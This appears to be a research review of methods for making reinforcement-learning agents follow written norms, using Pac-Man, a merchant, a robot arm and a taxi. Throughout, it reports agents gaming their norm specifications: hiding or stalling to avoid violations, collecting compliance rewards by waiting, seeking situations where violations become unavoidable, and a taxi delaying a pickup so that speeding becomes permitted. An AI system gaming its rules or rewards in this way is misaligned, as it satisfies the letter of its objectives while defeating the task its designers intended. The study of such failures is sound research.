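Pac-Man sometimes has no lawful move. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this can happen in only two situations in the vegan game. Either two scared ghosts block both ways out of a corridor or corner, or one scared ghost stands beside Pac-Man in a dead end.

The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each move, it assumes that the move is obligatory and runs the prover again. It scores the move by subtracting the number of rules this assumption defeats from the number that apply, and offers the agent the moves with the highest score. The researchers based this method on a principle from Mīmāṃsā, an ancient Indian school of philosophy, that favours the norm in conflict with the fewest others. The extra computation took 45.6 milliseconds on average.

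This procedure can also enforce contrary-to-duty obligations. The researchers added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still. They tested it on a recorded case with one ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the northwest. Without the rule, the supervisor rated going west, going east and stopping as equally bad. With it, the supervisor offered only stopping, because either move would also have broken the new rule.

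Simply counting violations treats every norm as equally important. In a dissertation, Neufeld addresses this by adding a second copy of the prohibition on eating the blue ghost, so that eating it breaks one more rule than eating the orange one. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man then ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones. This works, but an auditor might well think the copy is a mistake and delete it.

### How filtering affects play

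Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent on 250 games without any norms, then tested it for 1,000 games under each of several norm bases. The value function was a weighted sum of features such as the distance to a ghost.

| Norms in the supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
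| Don't eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and stay out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The basic prohibition removed about 98 per cent of ghost-eating and barely changed the share of games won. The score fell because ghosts are worth up to 800 points a game. The third row shows the researchers' own vegetarian version, which permits eating the orange ghost. They produced it by deleting a rule, and Neufeld's dissertation reports the same behaviour when an explicit permission is added instead.

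The fourth row is more worrying for anyone who wants to edit norms. Pac-Man can win without power pellets, and forbidding them ensures that the ghosts are never scared, so Pac-Man never has to eat a ghost. The ban worked as written, but the agent lost most of its games. Its value function still rated the power pellets highly, and when the supervisor removed the move towards one, the next best choice was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man could then wait beside the pellet until a ghost caught it. The ban also created more places where ghosts could trap it. In the last row, some of the food was off limits, so winning was impossible.

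One violation went unrecorded in a preliminary test of the vegetarian game. Pac-Man and the blue ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked the move, but the game made it scared before resolving the collision. Pac-Man therefore ate a forbidden ghost without breaking any rule as encoded in the supervisor.

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues responded to such cases by adding a rule against entering certain cells when a ghost was near. Over 100 games, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one to none, too small a change to show that the rule worked. In the later tests of 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts with or without the rule.

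### Punishing violations during training

A filter acts only when a forbidden move is available, so it would let the delivery robot drive all the way to the private room before turning it back at the door. To teach an agent to consider its norms when planning, Neufeld uses the prover during training. The agent is punished whenever it takes an action that the prover shows to be forbidden, and it learns a second value function for these punishments alongside the one for the game.

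Neufeld combines the game rewards and the punishments in two ways. The first multiplies the punishments by a weight and adds them to the rewards. The second keeps only the actions with the best expected compliance and picks the one most valuable for the game.

Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies are the most compliant, because doubling it doubles every policy's total and leaves their order the same. If compliance strictly comes first, the punishment therefore doesn't need to be tuned. In a weighted sum, however, halving the punishment without changing the weight makes each violation count half as much. Some weight is always large enough to give compliance priority, but someone still has to find it.

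The next table compares the methods over 1,000 test games per agent. The small maze has 5 by 3 cells and one ghost, and the agent stores its values in a table. In the full maze, the agent uses weighted features as before. The results for training come from the weighted sum, but the strict ordering gave identical figures in the small maze.

| Method | Small maze: won | Score | Ghosts per game | Full maze: won | Score | Ghosts per game |
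|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Filtering only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |

In the small maze, filtering prevented every violation but made the agent much worse at the game. Training improved its play, but the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games. It won most often with both, and its single violation was another collision at the power pellet. Neufeld considers training more effective than filtering in the full maze, but the agent ate 34 ghosts with training and 43 with filtering, a difference that could be due to chance.

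Neufeld didn't report figures for the strict ordering in the full maze. Under that ordering, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it couldn't break any rule.

### Counting violations

Norm-guided training can't handle contrary-to-duty obligations, because the punishment is the same whether an action breaks one norm or several. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) shows this with the simulated merchant, which must stay out of dangerous areas and negotiate if attacked in one. The trained merchant entered dangerous areas only where it had to, but then fought the bandits, because fighting was more profitable than handing over the goods and brought the same punishment.

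The 2024 method starts by redefining a violation as something that the prover can show to be obligatory but can't show to be the case. The original supervisor checked only for forbidden actions, so it had to translate each "counts as" norm into rules about prohibitions. This approach fails when a duty can be fulfilled in several ways. If unloading the goods and singing both count as negotiating, such a translation would make both obligatory, although the merchant can do only one thing at a time. Under the new definition, either action fulfils the duty, and a person can write the norm simply as "singing counts as negotiating".

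The agent then chooses its action in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violating steps from now on, giving later steps less weight.
2. Of those, it keeps the actions that violate the fewest norms now.
3. Of those, it takes the one with the highest value for its task.

In the dangerous area, fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one, so the merchant unloads. Neufeld also tested a map where avoiding one dangerous area forced the merchant through two others later, and the merchant deliberately entered the first. An auditor who saw only that step would record an avoidable violation, although it prevented two later ones.

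The long-term estimate counts each step on which the agent violates at least one norm, regardless of how many it violates. Apart from discounting, the agent would therefore prefer one step that breaks three norms to two steps that break one each. All norms also count equally, and Neufeld leaves weighted violations to future work. Neufeld also leaves for later duties that extend over time, such as the delivery robot's duty to report before its next delivery, because this logic can't express them directly.

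To save computing time, Neufeld also precomputed a table of the number of violations for every combination of relevant labels and actions. For the merchant, this took 484 milliseconds and cut training time by 99.5 per cent. But the number of combinations doubles with each added label, so the table could become too large for a long norm base.

### Reading and editing the agent

With filtering, an auditor can read the norms. For any step, the auditor can also read the facts, the rules that applied and the moves the supervisor removed. When no move complies, the supervisor saves a report with the positions and the available moves so someone can reconstruct the case. These reports revealed the traps in the maze. The value function still determines which compliant move the agent prefers and whether it heads towards a trap, and the norm base contains nothing about either.

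After norm-guided training, the agent can run without the supervisor, but then it acts on numbers again. Neufeld points out that these numbers preserve only one thing about the original norms, which is how likely violations are. One remedy is to store the violation counts and restart the supervisor to write a report whenever the chosen action has a count above zero.

The two methods also respond differently when the norms are edited. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost in the full maze, the filtered agent ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The filtered agent needed no retraining because its value function didn't depend on the norms. The norm-guided agent did need retraining, and it still avoided both ghosts afterwards because its features included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours. Its inputs had to be redesigned with separate features for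 the two ghosts, after which it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game, but also 20 orange ones over 1,000 games.

If an agent keeps learning while a filter supervises it, a new permission can change what it learns. Neufeld and colleagues tried a norm base that let Pac-Man eat any ghost once it had eaten one in violation of the rules. The supervisor stored the first violation as a lasting fact, which activated a defeater. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. The researchers think the extra rewards taught it to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. That is plausible, but 55 violations is only slightly more than the 43 ghosts Pac-Man had eaten under the basic prohibition. They suggest withholding rewards that result from violations.

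### Legal rules for a robot arm

The game gives Pac-Man's supervisor exact positions, but a robot usually has to infer them from a camera. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (September 2026), Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues apply defeasible deontic logic in this harder setting. A simulated robot arm has to push a cube across a 3-by-3 grid, from one cell to the opposite one, without illegally entering the centre.

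The arm plans with a world model, a neural network that uses a camera image to predict the result of a push. The prediction is an encoding, a list of numbers. Probes trained to read such encodings extract the cube's position and the colour of a sign, and these become the facts for the legal rules. The planner builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three in a row, and discards those it predicts will be illegal. The arm carries out the first push of the chosen plan, then the planner starts again.

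Entering the centre is forbidden by default. When the sign is yellow, the arm must take the cube to a checkpoint. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and entry is permitted. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. An illegal entry also creates a contrary-to-duty obligation to leave the centre.

The rule for the red sign is readable but misleading. It obliges the cube to enter the centre, which conflicts with the general prohibition. Neither rule outranks the other, so they cancel out, and entering and staying out are both permitted. Another rule requires the arm to stop whenever both are permitted. An auditor who read only the red-sign rule would expect the cube to enter the centre, but the arm stops.

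Waldner and colleagues ran three versions of the planner for 400 episodes each. One ignored the law, another discarded illegal pushes, and the third added a penalty for each violation equal to half a cell's distance from the goal. Judged only by the rule about the centre, they complied in 11.3, 65.5 and 44.8 per cent of episodes respectively. They reached the goal in 99.8, 66.2 and 95.8 per cent. Penalising violations thus led to many more violations than ruling them out, as it did for the delivery robot.

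Most of the violations by the law-abiding planner came from errors about the cube's position. It complied with the full set of rules in 64.7 per cent of episodes, and in 93 per cent when it had exact positions from the simulator. The average error was 3.1 centimetres, in cells 13.3 centimetres wide, and one error in a hundred exceeded 19 centimetres. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7 per cent, and success rose as well. The errors also led to false accusations, since the cube wasn't in the centre in 68 of the 129 cases where the planner came under a duty to leave it.

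The planner did respond to changes in the law. It moved the cube into the centre in 7.4 per cent of the decisions where it could have done so illegally, and in 53.5 per cent of those where a green sign permitted it. In another test, the researchers changed the law during the run, without retraining the world model. They withdrew any permission to be in the centre and required the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre when the law changed in 152 of the 400 episodes, and in 114 of those it was out by the next step. It returned to its starting cell in 329 episodes. Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

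The system logs every legal decision with the rule and the facts behind it. By comparing this log with the simulator's records, an auditor can tell whether an error came from the reasoning or from the perceived facts. But the auditor can't tell from the log what the rule means. "Not in the centre" could apply to the cube's midpoint or to any part of it, and to its whole path or only to where it comes to rest. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same episodes under these interpretations, the law-abiding planner's compliance with this rule ranged from 65.5 to 97.8 per cent. They recommend that each rule come with the measurement its drafters intended.

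## A deep network trained with a written penalty for each norm

The normative supervisor's logic can't directly express duties that extend over time. In another group of systems, each norm is a temporal-logic formula with a point penalty attached, and the agent learns from the penalties. Similar penalties caused trouble for the delivery robot, but here each one belongs to a norm that a person can read.

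### A vacuum cleaner that may suspend its norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, gave each norm a formula and a weight. Their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has four:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are talking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

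At every step, the robot may suspend any of these norms. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Each step of delay reduces this penalty by 1 per cent. The robot plans its actions to minimize the total penalty.

In one scenario, broken glass is on the floor, and a person in the next room has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass for a single step has an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000/8 = 5,001. Vacuuming it damages the robot, which has a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums.

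In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. The call has an 80 per cent chance of still going on when the robot arrives one step later, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass.

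If each step of delay reduced the penalty by only half a per cent, leaving the glass would incur a total penalty of 200, and the robot would vacuum it up instead. The decision therefore depends on the discount rate, which appears in none of the norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. Their method also needs a complete model of how actions change the world, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

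### Why paying for compliance fails

A restraining bolt works without such a model. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes the name from a device that owners in Star Wars attach to their droids to restrict the droids' behavior. In one example, a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party has data on where the guests are but not on how old they are. The bolt has access to the missing information and contains a formula requiring one drink and one snack for everybody and no alcohol for minors. Whenever the events so far satisfy the formula, the robot receives an extra reward.

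The robot also receives the current state of the formula's automaton as input, so it can tell whether a guest has already had a drink. It learns by trial and error, and nobody has to specify how its other inputs relate to the facts in the formula.

Rewards of this kind cause problems when a norm is conditional. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. A car rewarded whenever it satisfies this rule is also rewarded on an empty road, where the rule is satisfied simply because there are no pedestrians. It may then collect more reward by driving around than by reaching its destination.

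*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) works this out for the simulated merchant. The merchant earns 50 points for gathering wood or ore and 100 for each item it brings to market. A norm forbids cutting wood, and the bolt pays a reward r for every step on which the merchant complies. The merchant starts in a dangerous area. It can fight its way out and gather either ore alone or both ore and wood. It can also stay there and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, collecting r each time, then lose 50 points at the end.

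With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying is better than cutting wood only if r is above 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or 103.1. But the obedient trip takes ten steps, so staying put brings five more payments. The merchant sets off only if r is below 60.0, and no value of r meets both conditions.

This calculation assumes that the payments resume after the merchant has cut wood. Under the formula as written, "always" stays false after one violation, so the payments would stop permanently. By the same arithmetic, any reward between about 22 and 60 would then work in this example. But a merchant that had cut wood once would have no further reason to obey, and a reward above 60 would still make it stall.

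### Charging for violations

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the scheme. For each norm, a normative restraining bolt has a formula that describes violations and a penalty for committing them. The merchant loses points when it cuts wood and gets nothing for leaving trees alone, so it can't gain points by waiting.

Violation formulas begin with "eventually", so they remain true once they have come true. If the delivery robot were penalized for as long as the formula was true, it would keep losing points for the rest of the day after one trip through the private room. If it were penalized only once, all later trips would go unpenalized. The automaton therefore resets after each violation. For the duty to report before the next delivery, it returns from "violated" to "nothing owed".

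A duty to maintain a condition needs a different reset. Suppose the robot must keep its warning light on from dusk to dawn, and the light goes off at nine. The duty still applies, so the automaton returns to "light required", the state it was in just before the violation. The robot then receives another penalty for each further step that the light stays off before dawn.

Separate penalties also handle the merchant's contrary-to-duty obligation, which single formulas for full or weak compliance could not. The merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 if bandits attack it there and it doesn't hand over its goods. In the test, it handed over the goods in the area it was forced to cross and avoided the other one. The researchers explain that without the reset, it would have entered both areas, since it would have been punished either way after the first violation.

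An exception is a formula with a reward that cancels the penalty. The merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood but gains 100 if it has no wood yet, and it learned to cut wood exactly once. Anyone who edits the norms has to keep these two numbers equal. Deleting only the prohibition would give the merchant a bonus of 100 for cutting wood, and halving only the penalty would give it a bonus of 50.

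### Strict priorities and exact penalties

Neufeld and colleagues had found these penalties by trial and error. A year later, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, presented a way to calculate them. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), an agent learns a separate value function for each goal. With this method, designers only have to rank the norms by priority.

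The method first keeps only the policies with the fewest expected violations of the highest norm, giving later violations less weight. Among these, it keeps the ones with the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on, with the agent's task last. No improvement on a lower norm can make up for even a tiny loss on a higher one.

To find the penalties, the program first works out every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under limits, to find the smallest penalties that make the desired policy the best one. For the merchant's contrary-to-duty obligation, it found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 instead of 5 and 120.

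The researchers also tested a case where two norms conflicted. The merchant had to reach the market before sunset and stay out of dangerous areas, but the only road led through one. The researchers ranked the deadline above the ban. The merchant crossed the unavoidable area but stayed out of a second one, although going through it would have brought in more resources.

The penalty was 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though meeting the deadline was the more important norm. This is probably because the merchant already earns points at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there, while only a large penalty can outweigh the resources beyond the second dangerous area. An auditor who read the penalties as a ranking would get the priorities backwards.

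Calculating these two numbers took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even for a small map. In the worst case, the program has to consider every way of assigning an action to each state. With five actions and 20 states, there are about 95 trillion such assignments.

The separate value functions make some edits easy. Someone can switch off a norm by setting its penalty to zero, and the program may have to repeat the linear programming but not the computationally intensive search through policies. In a test, a permission to cut wood came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second, and then obeyed the prohibition again. However, the agent learned its other value functions while the norm applied, so their values may be too low for options the norm prohibited.

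### A weaker ordering

Under a strict order, the self-driving car that ranks avoiding collisions first never leaves the garage. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues moved normative bolts to neural networks and abandoned both the strict order and the exact calculation, which would have been infeasible in Pac-Man. Instead, they train agents with many combinations of penalties and rate the resulting behaviour with the formula

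average score / maximum score + Σ b^rank × (share of possible violations avoided),

where the sum is over all norms. More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms can share a rank. The number b sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it, and a sufficiently large b restores the strict order.

Suppose avoiding collisions has rank 1. A car that drives avoids 99.9 per cent of possible collisions and gets the maximum score of 1 for its trips, while a parked car avoids all collisions and scores 0. With b = 10, driving gets a rating of 1 + 9.99 = 10.99 and parking gets 10. Parking gets the higher rating only if b is above 1,000.

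Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10. For one set of norms, they checked the effect of other values. Raising b reduced violations of the higher norm slightly but greatly increased violations of the lower one. This supports their case for a weaker order, but it also means that b is a judgement, separate from the norms themselves, about how much one norm matters compared with another.

An optimisation program searched for penalties between 50 and 5,000, running 100 trials for each norm base. Each trial trained five agents and tested each one on 1,000 games. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so a search that trained every agent for that long would take about 2,500 core-hours. On the merchant's map, the same kind of search found different penalties than the exact method did, but both led to the same policy.

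### Six norm bases in Pac-Man

This version of Pac-Man has a maze of 5 by 18 cells, 55 food pellets and a maximum score of 1,795. The network receives 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, and the state of each automaton. Neufeld and colleagues compared two training methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DQN estimates the value of each action, as the delivery robot's table does, while PPO directly adjusts the probability of each action in small steps.

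They combined four norms into six norm bases:

- Vegan: eat no ghosts.
- Permission: eating the blue ghost is allowed.
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- Penalty: after eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

For each row of the table, the researchers trained 20 agents and tested each on 10,000 games. Forbidden ghosts are those the vegan norm rules out, except any the permission allows. The rows without norms count all ghosts.

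| Norms | Method | Games breaking "hungry" | Forbidden ghosts per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 64.7% | 3.71 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegan, permission | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| Vegan, permission | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
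| Hungry | DQN | 12.1% | – | 82.4% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6% | – | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan, permission | DQN | 17.3% | 0.206 | 89.4% | 1,223 |
| Hungry, vegan, permission | PPO | 4.8% | 0.400 | 86.4% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | DQN | 11.9% | 0.860 | 77.4% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

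The vegan norm almost eliminated ghost-eating. With DQN, the score fell by about 620 points, less than the 742 points that 3.71 ghosts are worth, because the agent won more often.

The permission had different effects on the two methods. DQN agents ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, about as many as without any norms. PPO agents ate only 0.73, probably because the features they received made it difficult to tell the ghosts apart. Agents don't violate a norm when they leave a permission unused, so this problem doesn't show up in PPO's low violation count. An auditor who read the norm base would expect Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts freely, but the PPO agents had learned something closer to the original prohibition.

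The researchers also compared their results on these two norm bases with published figures for two rival methods, one of them the policy fixes covered later. For the vegan norm, the rivals had 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game, clearly worse than the normative bolts. With the permission added, the rivals had 0.03 and 0.05, about the same as the bolts. The rivals need an abstract model of the game, while the bolts need more training games.

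### The hungry vegan

Pac-Man must break either the hungry norm or the vegan norm to reach 100 points. The researchers gave the hungry norm priority, so Pac-Man's best option is to eat one ghost early and no others. Whether it learns this depends on the penalties.

In this maze, an agent that wins without eating ghosts scores about 950 points, with 550 for the food and 500 for the win, less about 100 for the steps. Each ghost eaten adds 200. Suppose a game ends after 200 steps, so an agent that hides the whole time and eats nothing scores −200. The next table gives the total for three ways of playing, with invented penalties and no discounting.

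| Penalty for "hungry" | Penalty for "vegan" | Eat one ghost early, then win | Eat no ghosts and win | Hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 550 | −50 | −200 |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | −150 | −50 | −200 |
| 2,500 | 1,500 | −350 | −1,550 | −200 |

With penalties of 1,000 and 600, Pac-Man eats one ghost. It leaves the second alone because eating it would earn 200 points but incur a penalty of 600. Raising the vegan penalty from 600 to 1,300 makes Pac-Man eat none. This reverses the priority of the two norms without changing their text.

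Penalties of 2,500 and 1,500 are in the same proportion as 1,000 and 600, but with them Pac-Man does best by hiding. Hiding breaks neither norm, because the hungry norm rules out reaching 100 points without having eaten a ghost but doesn't require Pac-Man to reach 100 points. The search showed similar effects. Too high a vegan penalty could increase violations of the hungry norm, and large penalties for either norm lowered the score.

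The PPO agents came close to the intended behaviour. They broke the hungry norm, the most important one, in 3.6 per cent of games. They ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game, and more than one in 5.6 per cent of games. With the same written norms and penalties, the DQN agents broke the hungry norm in 40.6 per cent of games, more than ten times as often. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN because the researchers had used PPO to search for the penalties.

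DQN played worse than its violation counts suggest. It ate a ghost in at most 9.3 per cent of games and broke the hungry norm in 40.6 per cent. The remaining half count as fully compliant, but DQN must have ended them without eating a ghost or reaching 100 points, whether by hiding or by getting caught early. Its poor play shows only in its win rate of 18 per cent and its average score of 44.

DQN agents never broke the added duty to stop after eating a ghost, and PPO agents broke it about three times in 1,000 games. DQN agents also broke the hungry norm much less often than before, in 11.9 per cent of games, although the new duty applies only after Pac-Man has eaten. The researchers had run a new search for the penalties, which may explain this improvement better than the duty does.

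Changing the penalties alone can make such a difference. Neufeld and colleagues also report results for DQN with an alternative set of penalties on the hungry norm base with the permission. With the norms unchanged, violations of the hungry norm fell from 17.3 to 7.8 per cent of games, and forbidden ghosts fell from 0.206 to 0.052 per game.

### Learning from the screen

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. The network received two successive greyscale frames, at a third of the original height and width, and still received the states of the automata. Under the vegan norm, these agents ate an average of 0.0009 ghosts per game, fewer than the agents that learned from features did.

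With the permission added, the agents ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts per game, about twice as many as before. Scared ghosts turn a very pale orange or blue, which makes them hard to tell apart. Agents trained with the hungry norm alone broke it in 13.9 per cent of games on average, and in 7.4 per cent in the best trial.

Training on images failed for the norm bases that combine the hungry and vegan norms, so the researchers left those results out. They attribute the failure to the delay in the hungry penalty, which comes only at 100 points, long after the chances to eat a ghost. The vegan penalty comes as soon as Pac-Man eats one, so the network has to learn from the late penalty that it should have accepted the immediate one.

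Even in the image runs, the automata got their facts directly from the game. The researchers expect that if a program had to recognise these facts in the images, its errors would cause missed and unjustified punishments during training. The automata must keep running after training because the network needs their states, so the same errors could also mislead a trained agent about which duties are in force.

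### Auditing and editing the trained network

The norm base itself is easy to read because each norm has its own formula. An attentive reader of the hungry norm could notice that hiding satisfies it. The automata keep running, so they could also log every violation and every outstanding duty, which the delivery robot's value table could not do.

To find out which norm the agent would follow in a conflict, an auditor would have to calculate it from the penalties, the game's rewards and the discount factor, as in the invented example. That calculation only predicts what a perfectly trained agent would do. The 2025 method came with a proof that the best policy under its calculated penalties follows the order of priority, but nothing guarantees that a neural network will find that policy.

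Testing is therefore the only way to check whether the network obeys its norms. The tests were thorough for a maze of this size, with 20 agents playing 10,000 games each. The PPO agents trained under the vegan norm ate about 960 ghosts in those 200,000 games. That rate is low, but it is little evidence of how often they would eat ghosts in a maze with a different layout.

Edits to the norms take effect slowly. If someone withdraws the permission to eat blue ghosts, a trained agent will keep eating them until it is retrained, whereas the supervisor's filter would apply the change at the next move. The 2026 system also dropped the separate value functions that let the merchant's designers switch norms on and off, because standard deep reinforcement learning software doesn't support them. Adding a norm may also require a new search for penalties, since the old ones were chosen for the old combination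 of norms.

Another weakness is that whoever writes a norm base can't foresee every situation in which breaking a norm would be justified. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) addresses this with an extension that treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation when the values behind the norm justify it. An agent could then make an exception that nobody had written down, and an auditor would have to examine the values as well as the norms to predict it.

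## Exceptions learned from data as graphs of arguments

An agent that weighs the values behind a norm might cope with exceptions that nobody foresaw. Another approach is to use decisions in which people applied or waived a norm to learn when it applies. Alcaraz takes this approach and represents the exceptions to each norm as a graph of arguments.

### Arguments and attacks

Formal argumentation, in the abstract version that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, leaves aside the content of arguments and records only which arguments attack which others. In a drawing, the arguments are points and the attacks are arrows between them. A program decides which arguments to accept as follows:

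1. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks.
2. It rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. It accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, then returns to step 2 until nothing changes.

The accepted arguments form the grounded extension, the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. A set defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. Every graph has one grounded extension, and a computer can find it quickly. Alcaraz's program took 6 milliseconds on a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks.

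One of Alcaraz's examples is a self-driving taxi that must not speed. The prohibition is an argument in the graph. "The customer is late" attacks it, and "there are no exceptions in cities" attacks "the customer is late". If the customer is on time, nothing attacks the prohibition and it applies. If the customer is late on a country road, the program accepts the lateness argument and rejects the prohibition, so the taxi may speed. If the customer is late in a city, the program accepts the argument about cities and rejects the one about lateness, so it accepts the prohibition again, which researchers call reinstatement.

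Pac-Man's supervisor could express the same chain with defeasible rules and a ranking. In the graph, an exception to an exception needs only one more arrow. But if two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them, the program accepts neither, just as two unranked defeasible rules block each other.

### Combining the views of several parties

People may disagree about when a norm applies. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre designed a moral adviser for such cases in *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018). In one example, it advises a smart home on behalf of the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Each party has a model, called an avatar, that produces arguments from the facts of the situation. The adviser first checks whether these arguments settle the question between them. If they don't, it reasons from all the parties' norms together. If that also fails, it applies rules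 about whose view takes precedence in the circumstances.

Jiminy picks permissible actions before the agent acts, so it can't learn from what happens afterwards. Alcaraz and three colleagues had earlier built AJAR, a system that judges a learning agent after each action. Each of its judges handles one moral value, such as environmental sustainability, and has its own graph of arguments. The judge's score is the number of accepted arguments in favour of the agent's conduct divided by the total number of accepted arguments for and against it, so two in favour and one against give 2/3. AJAR then combines these scores with the reward for the task, so a large enough task reward can again outweigh wrongdoing.

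The dissertation's own system, π-NoCCHIO, combines Jiminy's avatars and AJAR's judging with the separate value function for violations from Neufeld's norm-guided training. After each action, it goes through four steps:

1. A labelling function turns the state into facts, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "in a city".
2. Each avatar turns the facts into arguments. For example, the police avatar produces "parking nearby" if there is a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces.
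3. For each norm, the program merges the avatars' arguments and attacks into one graph and computes the grounded extension. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties can remove one of the attacks.
4. If the norm is in the extension and the agent hasn't complied with it, the agent receives a signal of −1.

Suppose the taxi has stopped on a city street next to an almost empty car park. Stopping on the road is forbidden, but the taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt. The police avatar's argument "parking nearby" attacks that exemption, so the prohibition applies and the taxi has broken it.

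If the parties' ranking doesn't settle a dispute, the program leaves the norm out of the extension and records no violation. The agent therefore isn't held to a prohibition while the argument about it is unresolved. A designer who wanted a cautious agent would have to reverse this default.

### A margin for small risks

The trained agent chooses its actions by the strict order from Neufeld's training, minimizing expected violations first and maximizing reward second. Like the self-driving car that stays in the garage, it may therefore give up a large reward to avoid a tiny risk. Alcaraz's alternative, called δ-lexicographic selection, keeps every action whose expected violations are within a margin δ of the minimum, then selects the one with the highest reward. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict rule selects the first action.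 With δ set to 0.3, the agent keeps the first two and selects the second. The margin also prevents the agent from discarding an action because of a small error in its estimates.

But the agent applies the margin again at each decision, so a margin of 1 doesn't limit the agent to one violation per trip. The number also has no obvious meaning for someone who reads the norms. *Normative Profiles in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alcaraz, Ceci and Bianculli, instead uses two parameters called reluctance and prudence. In four test scenarios, changing these parameters moved an agent between always following norms and weighing the norms against its task.

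### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO in a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The taxi earned 100 points for taking a passenger to a building, and lost 1 point for each slow step or half a point for each fast one. It could pick up one passenger on the road, or lose 5 more points by picking up another at a parking spot. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. Only the last two had exceptions, and Alcaraz wrote all the arguments by hand.

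After 2 million training steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, the taxi scored 77. The best possible score without violations was 79. The taxi wasted a move because its inputs didn't show exactly when morning would turn into day.

In another version, there was no time penalty until the taxi had a passenger, and picking one up earned extra points. The taxi reached the best score without violations, 140.5. But it waited until evening to pick up its passenger, because the taxi company's avatar counted any passenger on board in the evening as late, which let the taxi speed legally. The point values imply that waiting gained it about 4.5 points.

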